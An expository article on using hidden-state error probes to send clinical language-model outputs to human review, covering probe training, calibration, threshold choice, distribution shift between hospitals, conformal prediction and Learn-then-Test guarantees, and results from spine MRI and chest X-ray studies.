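# Hidden-state error probes as triggers for human review of clinical AI, and whether they transfer between sites

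## How a probe on hidden states can send a clinical output to human review

A hidden-state error probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a language model's output is wrong, using numbers the model computes while producing it. In a clinic, an estimate that passes a threshold can trigger a review, in which a clinician checks the output before anyone uses it (deferral). Otherwise, the output goes on without prompted review (release). Clinicians would save little time if they had to check every output, but without any checks they would miss mistakes, which *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) warns can be stated in very certain language.

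Whoever sets that threshold does so using particular patients, a particular record format and a particular base model (the language or vision-language model whose hidden states the probe reads), so it may not work at another hospital. Three claims are easily confused, and each needs its own evidence: that the probe ranks wrong outputs above correct ones, that its scores match the observed frequency of errors, and that a fixed threshold keeps the error rate it had when it was chosen.

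### From a radiology report to an error score

In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2024) had language models read reports of lower-spine MRI scans and decide whether certain kinds of narrowing were present. One report describes a narrowed exit foramen (the opening through which a nerve leaves the spine) and a compressed nerve root at spinal level L5-S1, but never uses the term for this narrowing, "foraminal stenosis". Suppose a model is asked whether this report shows foraminal stenosis at L5-S1 and answers "no". The answer is wrong, but nothing about that one word would alert a reader to the error.

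To produce that answer, the model splits the report into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a report of 300 tokens produces 9,600 hidden states, of which a typical probe uses one.

The choice of token matters a good deal. Many developers use the last token of the output, because in these models each position can draw on everything before it and nothing after it. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that probes work better on the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, with one 7-billion-parameter model, moving the probe from the last generated token to the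 answer token raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. (AUROC is the probability that a random wrong output gets a higher error score than a random correct one; 0.5 is chance.) In the spine example, the answer token is "no". Other designs pool several tokens. Strong and colleagues average the final layer's vectors over the whole output. The system in *Relational Deep Dive* (2025), which fills database tables from documents, combines the mean and the maximum over the tokens of each extracted value.

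There is also no agreed layer to probe. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in open-weight models' calls to software tools. They trained a separate probe at every recorded layer, and the middle to late layers did best. Developers usually try many layers and keep the one that performs best, so the choice of layer is also fitted to the data they have.

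The probe itself is normally a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{wrong}\mid\mathbf{h})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, with each of its numbers rescaled to zero mean and unit variance. The probe multiplies each number by a weight in $\mathbf{w}$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total to an error score between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −1 gives 0.27.

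Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write out the training recipe. Run the base model on problems with known answers, save the hidden state for each output, and mark the output $y=1$ if the final answer is wrong and $y=0$ if it is correct. Then choose $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]+\frac{1}{2C}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

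Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. The last term keeps the weights small, and lowering $C$ shrinks them further. Yuan and colleagues needed only 100 maths problems for the fit. They repeated it at each candidate layer and kept the layer with the best AUROC under five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, scores the remaining fifth, and repeats until every fifth has been scored. Fitting the probe does not change the base model's weights.

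A probe with thousands of weights and only a hundred training examples could fit pure noise. One precaution is to shrink the input. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of failures in medical reasoning, compresses each hidden state to 50 numbers before the regression. Another precaution is to shuffle the correct/wrong labels and train again. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, did this with medical exam questions and got a mean AUROC of 0.488, about the same as guessing.

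### Where the labels come from

Training the probe this way assumes that someone can identify which outputs were wrong. Random labelling errors mostly waste training data, but systematic ones are worse because the probe learns the labeller's mistakes along with the model's.

The easiest way to label a model's answers as right or wrong is to compare them with an exam key, often using an automatic rule. Clinical text rarely comes with a key, so a clinician has to read the report and record what it describes. Strong and colleagues tested part of their system on 500 chest X-ray reports that experts had annotated in this way. Even careful human labels can be wrong. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had three judges fact-check sentences written by a model, and their average agreement was almost 98%. All three marked as false a sentence saying that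 Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, which Azaria and Mitchell point out is true in winter.

Longer outputs contain many claims, so developers often use another language model to judge them. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a model with web search to mark each name, date or citation as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the team planted 904 known errors in encyclopedia passages, the judge caught 80.6% and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. These error rates are high for labels used to build a safety device.

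*HalluCXR* (2026) reports a similar audit for chest X-rays, using a judge that receives both the radiologist's report and the model's output. The judge's severity ratings were within one grade of the human ratings in 97.1% of 175 samples. However, the scale has only three grades, so two ratings could differ by more than one grade only if one was "no clinical impact" and the other was the most serious grade.

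### What a threshold lets through

Suppose a hospital runs the spine model on 1,000 questions, 100 of the answers are wrong, and the system defers every answer with an error score of 0.2 or more. The counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Released | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The probe sends 200 of the 1,000 outputs to review, a deferral rate of 20%. The other 80% are released, and papers on selective prediction call this share coverage. Of the 800 released outputs, 30 contain errors, a rate of 3.75%, which the same papers call selective risk. Without the probe, it would have been 10%. Reviewers find no error in 130 of the 200 outputs they check. A lower threshold would catch some of the remaining 30 errors but would also send more correct outputs to review.

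Some studies average over this trade-off. They defer the least certain cases one by one, plot accuracy on the remaining cases, and report the area under that accuracy-rejection curve. The area is useful for comparing methods, but a hospital operates at one point on the curve and gets the error rate at that point. Studies can also avoid choosing a cutoff score by deferring a fixed number of cases. In a pilot, Strong and colleagues deferred the 30 most uncertain cases in a test set, about 5% of it. This method requires scoring the whole set first, so a clinic that handles reports as they arrive has to choose a cutoff score in advance.

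AUROC doesn't help in choosing the threshold, because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If every error score in the example were halved, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.2 would defer only the answers that originally scored 0.4 or more.

Calibration is the property that ties a score to a frequency: of all outputs with an error score near 0.3, about 30% should be wrong. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the outputs into $M$ bins by score and computes

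$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_m-\bar{y}_m\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, $\bar{p}_m$ is the mean score in the bin and $\bar{y}_m$ is the fraction that were wrong. Mishra and colleagues give 0.05 as the conventional ceiling for a well-calibrated score.

ECE can hide a large mismatch between scores and error rates when the mismatch is in a small bin. The released and deferred groups in the table can serve as two bins. If the released answers have a mean score of 0.10 when 3.75% are wrong, and the deferred answers' mean score equals their error rate, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05. If instead the released answers match and the deferred ones have a mean score of 0.60 when 35% are wrong, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, even though the mismatch is four times as large. Strong and colleagues criticize ECE for this on medical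 data, where one class is usually rare, and propose a version that gives small bins extra weight. With the setting they use, this version gives about 0.044 in the first case and 0.073 in the second. Binning also varies between papers. Mishra and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put an equal number of predictions in each bin, so their ECE figures are not directly comparable.

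A badly calibrated score can often be corrected after training, using labelled outputs that were not in the training data. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve from raw score to probability. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which follows the data more closely but needs more of it. Neither method adds information about which outputs are wrong. Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order as long as the fitted curve rises, so if the threshold is converted using the same curve, the same outputs go to review.

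### What the word "probe" can mean

Here, "error probe" means a probe that predicts whether the base model's own answer is wrong. The probe in the spine example does this, as do those of Orgad, Yuan, Yeats and their colleagues.

Mishra and colleagues' probe instead judges a proposed answer that the base model reads along with the question. Each question appears once with the right answer and once with a wrong option from the exam, so half the test items are wrong, and examiners wrote the wrong options to be plausible. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such a probe would also catch the mistakes a model makes on its own. The even split also matters for setting thresholds, since no clinic would knowingly deploy a model with such a high error rate.

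Strong and colleagues trained a small neural network on hidden states to predict the probability $p$ that a disorder is present. The system computes $2|p-0.5|$ and defers any case that scores below a threshold, so it defers when $p$ is close to 0.5. A probability of 0.6 scores 0.2, and one of 0.97 scores 0.94. *MedProb* (2026) also reads the medical answer from hidden states, in this case those of vision-language models. In one example, the prompted model described an image accurately but wrongly inferred a cartilage tumour and answered yes, while the probe correctly answered no. A diagnosis probe can therefore be right when the model it is attached to is wrong. But it has not been trained on the model's errors, and when it is confidently wrong about a patient, the case goes through without review.

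### Rival signals, and who can read hidden states

A probe competes with signals that need no training. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Self-consistency is the share of repeated sampled answers to the same question that match. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures the spread across groups, so two wordings of one diagnosis count as the same answer. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is right. Stated confidence is the figure the model gives when asked how sure it is. Yuan and colleagues found that it averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for correct reasoning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) combines the two approaches by training a probe on hidden states to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness.

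Probes need little extra computation because they reuse what the model already computes, whereas drawing five samples requires five times as much generation. It is less clear how much probes add to the signals available from the outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the available output-side signals into one strong detector, then added hidden states, which raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. A probe that performs well alone may therefore mostly duplicate information a clinic could get from the outputs.

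A clinic may not be able to use a probe, because probes require access to the model's activations. A hospital has that access when it runs an open-weight model on its own machines. Strong and colleagues list the lack of internal access among their reasons for avoiding proprietary models. A hospital that uses a closed model through a vendor's interface can still compare repeated samples or ask the model to state its confidence, but it depends on the vendor to supply the hidden states or to build, run and maintain the probe.

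### Origins

The idea grew out of work on whether language models can assess their own answers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and P(IK), where IK stands for "I know." P(IK) is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. They sampled 30 answers per question to create the labels and trained an extra output on top of the model. They also retrained the whole model, so P(IK) is a forerunner of the error probe rather than an example of one.

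*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Google's medical model Med-PaLM, brought deferral into the medical literature on language models. It tested deferral on Med-PaLM's parent model, Flan-PaLM, using agreement between samples rather than a probe. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues drew 41 answers to each question in MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and withheld the answer when too few of the samples agreed. With 45% of questions deferred, accuracy on the rest was 82.5%, compared with 67.6% in the main evaluation, where the model answered every question. In the terms used above, the released share was 55% and the error among released outputs was 17.5%. No clinician took over the withheld questions, so the experiment did not measure what a hospital would gain from deferral.

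Also in 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's hidden states without changing the model itself. They used 6,084 short statements on six topics and always tested on a topic absent from training. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the predicted probability that a statement was true, average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another. They then tested 245 sentences that the weaker of the two models had written. At the same cutoff, accuracy at the best layer was only 64%, although its AUROC was 0.76. When they used 30% of these sentences to choose a new cutoff, it was about 0.88 (0.81 to 0.91 across layers), and accuracy on the remaining sentences rose to 71%. The network ranked the model's own sentences fairly well but gave most of them high scores, so a cutoff of 0.5 let too many false ones pass as true.

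## Theory: why a threshold can fail when the ranking holds

Azaria and Mitchell's network ranked sentences fairly well but still needed a new cutoff when the sentences came from a different source. An error probe can have the same problem at a new hospital, where the error rate among released outputs can rise while the AUROC stays the same.

### Moving one threshold to three sites

Three rates determine what a threshold does. Let $\pi$ be the base error rate (the fraction of all outputs that are wrong), $s$ the share of wrong outputs that the threshold flags, and $f$ the share of correct outputs that it flags. The deferral rate is

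$$D=\pi s+(1-\pi)f$$

The released outputs are the errors that the threshold misses plus the correct outputs that it leaves alone, so the error among released outputs is

$$e=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

This is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{e}{1-e}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

The first factor depends on how often the base model is wrong at the site, and the second on where the threshold falls among the probe's scores. A hospital cannot work out either from the AUROC alone.

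Suppose 10% of 1,000 outputs at site A are wrong, and the threshold flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones. It then sends 260 outputs to human review, 80 wrong and 180 correct. Of the 740 it releases, 20 are wrong, or 2.7%. The odds that an output is wrong fall fourfold, from 1 to 9 among all outputs to 1 to 36 among those released.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
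| Base error rate | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Errors flagged | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Correct outputs flagged | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| Deferred, of 1,000 | 260 | 350 | 144 |
| Wrong outputs released | 20 | 50 | 37 |
| Error among released outputs | 2.7% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

At site B the base model is wrong 25% of the time, perhaps because the cases are harder, and the probe behaves exactly as before. The threshold still cuts the odds of error fourfold, but the initial odds are higher, so 50 of the 650 released outputs are wrong. Base error rates can differ by much more. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026), a study of probes on Gemma 3 models, reports rates from 6.2% to 71.5%. A threshold that cut the odds fourfold everywhere would leave 1.6% of released outputs wrong at the lowest rate and 39% at the highest.

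At site C the base error rate is 10% again, but the scores have shifted. The score here is the probe's raw total, before the logistic function converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the scores of correct outputs follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong outputs follow the same curve centred 1.68 higher. A threshold halfway between the two centres gives site A's rates, and the AUROC is 0.88. If a new report template lowers every score by 0.5, the outputs keep the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. But the threshold now flags only 63% of errors, and 4.3% of released outputs are wrong. The review workload also falls from 260 to 144, which a manager without labels could easily mistake for an improvement.

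*CHASE* (2026), a study of selective prediction, also describes how a fixed numerical threshold selects a different fraction of cases when the scale or spread of the scores changes. It therefore compares methods with the share of released cases set at 80% for every method.

A clinic could adjust the threshold until it defers 26% of outputs again. At site C, this lowers the threshold by the same 0.5 and restores site A's numbers. At site B, the clinic would have to raise the threshold, which would increase the error among released outputs from 7.7% to 10.5%.

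### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians classify these changes by what stays fixed. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but an output with a given hidden state is wrong as often as before. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the example of a system for MRI scans that was set up on equal numbers of infants and adults, then used where only 5% of patients are infants.

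In label shift, the base error rate changes, but the distribution of hidden states stays the same within wrong outputs and within correct outputs. Site B has label shift and no other kind of shift.

In the remaining case, often called concept shift, the relation between hidden state and error changes. Judging by its scores, site C is an example, since the odds of error at any given score are 2.3 times those at site A. A real move between hospitals may well involve all three kinds of change.

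Recalibration with local labels corrects the probabilities at sites B and C in the same way, by adding a constant to the log-odds. However, it doesn't restore the original error rate among released outputs. At site A, an output at the threshold has a 10% chance of being wrong. If site B recalibrates and defers every output with at least a 10% chance of being wrong, it defers 552 outputs, and 3.8% of the rest are wrong. Calibration does keep the expected error rate among released outputs below 10%, because each one has less than a 10% chance of being wrong.

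Site B would have to defer about 640 of its 1,000 outputs to get back to 2.7%. Recalibration can't reduce that number because it doesn't change the ranking of the outputs. If the shift has also damaged the ranking, the hospital needs enough labels to retrain the probe.

Label-shift correction tries to avoid new labels by working out the new base error rate from unlabelled outputs. Rearranging the deferral formula shows the principle:

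$$\pi=\frac{D-f}{s-f}$$

Site B has a deferral rate of 35%. Using $s$ and $f$ from site A, it correctly estimates its base error rate as (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.25. At site C the same calculation gives −9%, which is obviously wrong. But a fourth site where 10% of outputs are wrong and every score has risen by 0.3 would also defer about 350 outputs, so the formula would again give a base error rate of about 25%. Only 2.0% of its released outputs would be wrong, compared with 7.7% at site B. The deferral rate can't distinguish these two sites, but a modest random sample of labelled outputs could.

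### Split conformal prediction

So far the rates have been known exactly. In practice a hospital estimates them from a limited number of labels, and two methods turn such a sample into a guarantee. The older one, split conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers and bounds how often the set misses the true one. For the yes/no question about a narrowed spinal canal, it works like this:

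1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, compute a conformal score, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate. With 99 cases and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than that cutoff.

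The system can then release cases where one answer remains and defer the others.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. If the cases are exchangeable, the new case's score for its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when added to the 99 old scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however bad the model is, although a worse model produces less informative sets. But if scores at the new site run higher, the new case tends to rank near the top, and the 90% chance is no longer guaranteed.

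The guarantee also holds only on average over the labelled samples the hospital might have drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that, with a single sample of 1,000 cases and a 90% target, the true conformal coverage will typically be between 88% and 92%.

A more serious limitation for deferral is that conformal coverage differs from the accuracy of released outputs. A set that contains both "yes" and "no" always includes the correct answer, so all the misses are among the sets with a single answer. If coverage is 90%, and 60% of cases have a single answer and are released while the rest have both and are deferred, one in six released answers would be wrong.

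### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed a method that can bound the error among released outputs directly. One difficulty is that this error doesn't always fall as the threshold gets stricter. If the outputs that a stricter threshold removes are wrong less often than those that remain, the error rate among the rest goes up. The method therefore tests each candidate threshold as a separate hypothesis:

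1. Fix the probe, the tolerated error $\alpha$, the acceptable chance $\delta$ of a false certificate, and a list of candidate thresholds.
2. For each threshold, count the labelled outputs that it would release, $m$, and the wrong ones among them, $k$.
3. Compute a p-value: the probability of $k$ or fewer errors among $m$ outputs if the true error rate were $\alpha$.
4. Keep the thresholds with small enough p-values, allowing for the number of tests.
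5. Use the kept threshold that releases the most. If none survives, there is no certified threshold.

Suppose the 1,000 outputs at site A are the labelled sample, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. The threshold releases 740 outputs with 20 errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.0013. The correction in step 4 determines whether this is small enough. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the p-value must be below 0.0005, so the threshold fails. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the most promising threshold, usually the strictest, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Under this method, this threshold passes if all the earlier ones did. The hospital must choose the order before it looks at the labels.

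The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the labelled sample, the chosen threshold's true error rate among released outputs is at most 5%. This is closer to what a hospital wants than conformal coverage, but it requires a stronger assumption than exchangeability, namely that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that under exchangeability alone, the rates in even a large sample need not settle near the true rates, so a high-probability guarantee isn't possible. Several questions about the same scan are not independent, and *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) reports that treating correlated answers as independent produced a threshold that exceeded its error limit.

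A certificate from site A would be valid there, but the error rate at site B would still be 7.7%, above the 5% limit. Site C would stay within the limit at 4.3%, but only because the error rate at site A was somewhat below it. *CARE* (2026) reports a similar effect in medical summarization. It applied thresholds certified on one dataset for a 15% limit on omissions to another dataset, and 19 of 20 transfers stayed within the limit, while the exception reached 15.5%. The paper attributes this to the original thresholds operating well below 15%, notes that the guarantee no longer applies, and recommends recalibrating for a new domain. A wide margin is a sensible precaution, but nobody can know in advance how large a shift it will cover.

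### Reweighting old labels

Under covariate shift, a hospital can sometimes reuse another site's labels by giving more weight to the cases that resemble its own. In the MRI example, infants fall from 50% to 5% of patients and adults rise from 50% to 95%, so each infant gets a weight of 0.1 and each adult 1.9. Weighted conformal prediction then follows the same steps as before, but uses these weights to calculate the cutoff.

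Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage and averaging over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% after they deliberately changed the mix of inputs. Weighting with the true ratios restored coverage to 90.8%, but results varied more from split to split because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. A standard formula for that size is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. With the infant and adult weights, 1,000 labelled cases have an effective sample size of about 552.

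A hospital would have to estimate the true ratios from unlabelled inputs, which is hard when each input is a hidden state with thousands of numbers. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) lists an accurate ratio among the method's requirements, along with the covariate shift assumption. The old site's data must also include every kind of case that occurs at the new one, because no weight can make up for a missing record format, for example.

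The same approach works for label shift, with weights that depend on the label. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) found that true weights brought coverage close to its target, while estimated weights did slightly worse.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that suitable weights also restore coverage under more general shifts, as long as the old data include every kind of case. But when the relation between hidden state and error has changed, the weights depend on how errors relate to hidden states at the new site, which the hospital can't know without new labels. These theorems are all about conformal coverage, so weighting doesn't automatically extend a Learn-then-Test bound to a new site.

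| What changes | What must stay fixed | Repair without new labels | Repair with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | Chance of error at each hidden state | Weighted conformal prediction, given a good estimate of the input ratio | Recalibrate or certify a new threshold |
| Base error rate | Spread of hidden states among wrong outputs, and among correct ones | Label-shift correction | Estimate the new rate directly, then reset the threshold |
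| Relation between hidden state and error | Nothing in general | None in general | Recalibrate if the ranking holds; retrain the probe if not |

Angelopoulos and Bates also state a bound on coverage loss for shifts of unknown form. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. If every old case comes from a distribution at distance 0.05 from the new site's, 90% coverage could fall to about 80%. Because the distance is never known exactly, the bound is better used to warn that coverage may fall than to guarantee a coverage level.

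### What a bound costs in labels

The cheapest certificate comes from a sample with no errors. If the true error among released outputs were $\alpha$, the chance of seeing $m$ correct outputs in a row would be $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05:

$$m\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

At least 59 released outputs, all free of errors, are needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate among released outputs is below 5%. For a 1% limit, the number is 299. If the sample contains one error, the required sizes rise to 93 and 473. These figures assume a single threshold fixed in advance. If the threshold is chosen from 100 candidates, with a Bonferroni correction, an error-free sample needs 149 released outputs for the 5% limit and 757 for the 1% limit.

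Only released outputs count, so site A, which releases 74% of its outputs, would have to label about 80 random outputs to get 59 released ones, or about 404 to get 299. Routine review doesn't supply these labels because clinicians check only the deferred outputs. Someone has to audit a random sample of the released ones.

A sample of 59 is also likely to contain at least one error, and so fail to certify the threshold at 5%. The true error rate among released outputs at site A is 2.7%, but the chance that 59 of them contain no error is only about 20%. No number of labels could validly certify this threshold at 1%, because the true rate is higher than that. The hospital would have to choose a stricter threshold and review more outputs.

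### Groups and individual patients

All these guarantees hold on average over a site's cases. Suppose 40 of the 740 released answers at site A are about patients with previous spinal surgery, and all 20 errors are among them. Half of the answers about these patients are wrong, yet the error rate among all released answers is 2.7% and the certificate is still valid.

This can easily happen because the patients who most need protection are often a minority. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a conformal system that estimates which lung cancer patients will die within 24 months and releases those it classifies as low-risk. Of the 123 patients in the cohort, 28 (22.8%) died. If coverage is 90% overall, all the misses could be among the patients who died, and the prediction sets would then include the true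 outcome for only 56.1% of that group.

The observed result was close to this worst case. With one model, the uncorrected system sent every patient to review. Shifting all its scores by a constant to match the new death rate cut review to 42.5% of patients and barely changed overall coverage, from 91.7% to 91.0%, but the system then released 39.0% of the patients who went on to die. A second model released about 41% of them with or without the correction. These are averages over repeated splits of one small cohort, with only 31 patients used to set each threshold, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the cohort shows that a correction can reduce review and preserve average coverage while releasing many of the patients who later die.

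One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that this gives conformal coverage within each group, under exchangeability. The guarantee still holds if the mix of groups changes, as long as the behaviour within each group stays the same. It no longer holds if the behaviour within a group changes, and You, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* that separate thresholds cannot correct such a change at a new hospital.

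Separate thresholds also need many more labels. Certifying a 5% limit in five groups takes at least 295 error-free released outputs, 59 from each. When Li, Liu and colleagues set separate thresholds for patients who died and patients who survived, the first model released only 1.7% of those who died, but 95.6% of all patients went to review. At a 10% miss rate, the method needs at least nine deaths in the labelled sample to set a usable threshold for that group, and most of their samples had fewer.

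Dividing patients into ever smaller groups doesn't lead to a guarantee for each individual. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that when inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed coverage for every possible input, under any distribution, would be useless. For a numerical outcome, it would have to return an infinitely wide interval at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. No labelled case has exactly the same input as the new patient, so the data can't rule out that this input behaves differently from all the others. A clinician at site A can rely on 2.7% as the error rate across released answers, but has no such figure for the patient being treated.

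## Experiments within one dataset: how well probes find clinical errors

In experiments that train and test a probe on cases from the same source, none of the shifts described above should arise. These experiments show roughly the best a probe can do, since its AUROC can fall when the questions come from another exam corpus. Some count a missed diagnosis as an error, while others count a false sentence or a single unsupported word.

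### Deferring uncertain diagnoses from spine reports

The spine example comes from Strong and colleagues' guided deferral system. They took 100 reports of lower-spine MRI scans from Oxford and asked 18 yes/no questions about each, covering three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the spine. This gave 1,800 labels, about 95% of them "no". They trained a classifier on hidden states using 20% of the labels and tested it on 540, equivalent to 30 reports. The classifier predicts whether the disorder is present, not whether the model is wrong, and the system defers cases with predicted probabilities near 0.5 to a human.

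The base model was a 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu V2, an open model derived from Llama 2. Strong and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers from the 70-billion-parameter version, after discarding any that contradicted the annotations. The tuned model writes its top reason for the disorder, its top reason against it, and then a probability. The system can use this probability, the one from the hidden states, or the average of the two.

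| Source of the probability | F1 | ECE | Imbalanced ECE | Area under accuracy-rejection curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the text | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.988 |
| Hidden states | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.997 |
| Average of both | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.997 |

(F1 combines the share of positive calls that are right with the share of true positives found; 1 is perfect.)

An area of about 0.95 in the last column requires no skill, because a system that answered "no" to everything would be right about 95% of the time, and deferring its answers at random would leave that accuracy unchanged. The stated probabilities of the untuned 13-billion-parameter model did worse than that, at 0.897. The tuned model's hidden states still did clearly better than its stated probabilities.

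The two calibration columns tell different stories about the hidden states. An ECE of 0.01 is excellent, but most of the 540 cases are easy negatives with probabilities near zero. The imbalanced ECE, the version mentioned earlier that gives small bins extra weight, mixes each bin's share of the cases with an equal share for every bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\mathrm{Imb}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[(1-\gamma)\frac{|B_m|}{n}+\frac{\gamma}{M}\right]\bigl|\bar{p}_m-\bar{y}_m\bigr|$$

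They use ten bins and set $\gamma$ to 0.3, which gives a bin with 5 of the 540 cases a weight of 3.6% instead of 0.9%. The hidden-state score rises from 0.01 to 0.08, which implies an average mismatch of about 0.24 per bin. Some of this is probably chance, since a bin with four cases can only show a rate of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. But the middle bins are where the system decides what to defer, and the ordinary ECE gives them almost no weight.

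Strong and colleagues also tested the classification half of the system on 500 chest X-ray reports, with ten conditions per report. They had trained it on only 1,500 other reports, using labels from an automatic tool. Its average F1 across conditions was 0.905, compared with 0.896 for GPT-3.5 and 0.928 for GPT-4, so a small model on a hospital's own machines came close to the proprietary models of the time.

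### A pilot with 20 human reviewers

In a human pilot, Strong and colleagues gave the 30 most uncertain spine cases to 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them specialists in spinal disorders. Each participant first learned how the model had performed on earlier cases, then read a report and answered the question. Participants who agreed with the model moved on to the next case, while those who disagreed saw the model's reasons and stated probability and could then change their answer. For the report on the compressed nerve root at L5-S1, the model's guidance listed the narrowing as the reason for a diagnosis and the absence of the term "foraminal stenosis" as the reason against, and gave a probability of 60%.

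All 20 participants became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their minds depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply following it.

The design makes this result hard to extend to a clinic. Guidance appeared only when the participant and the model gave different answers to a yes/no question, so one of them was already right. If both made the same mistake, the participant got no prompt to reconsider. The pilot also had no comparison group that learned only that the model disagreed, so the disagreement itself may explain some of the improvement that seems to come from the written reasons. The pilot did not cover the 510 cases that the system would have released.

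Guidance doesn't help in every case, so the system in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) chooses for each case whether to release the AI's prediction, defer to a human reader with guidance, or defer without it. According to the paper, researchers in this field normally simulate the human readers, so even a pilot with 20 real readers is unusual.

### Unsupported statements in generated text

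A generated report can contain one false sentence among many true ones, so a reviewer given only one score for the whole report would not know where to look. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits chest X-ray reports written by the model MedVersa into single findings, such as the absence of a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and scores each one separately. A small attention network reads MedVersa's layer-16 hidden states for each finding's tokens and returns the probability that the finding is a hallucination.

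GPT-4o labelled each finding as fully, partly or not supported by the radiologist's report. Hardy and colleagues counted anything short of full support as a hallucination, so a true finding that the radiologist didn't write down would count as one. A probe on the model's sentences also can't flag a finding that the model left out.

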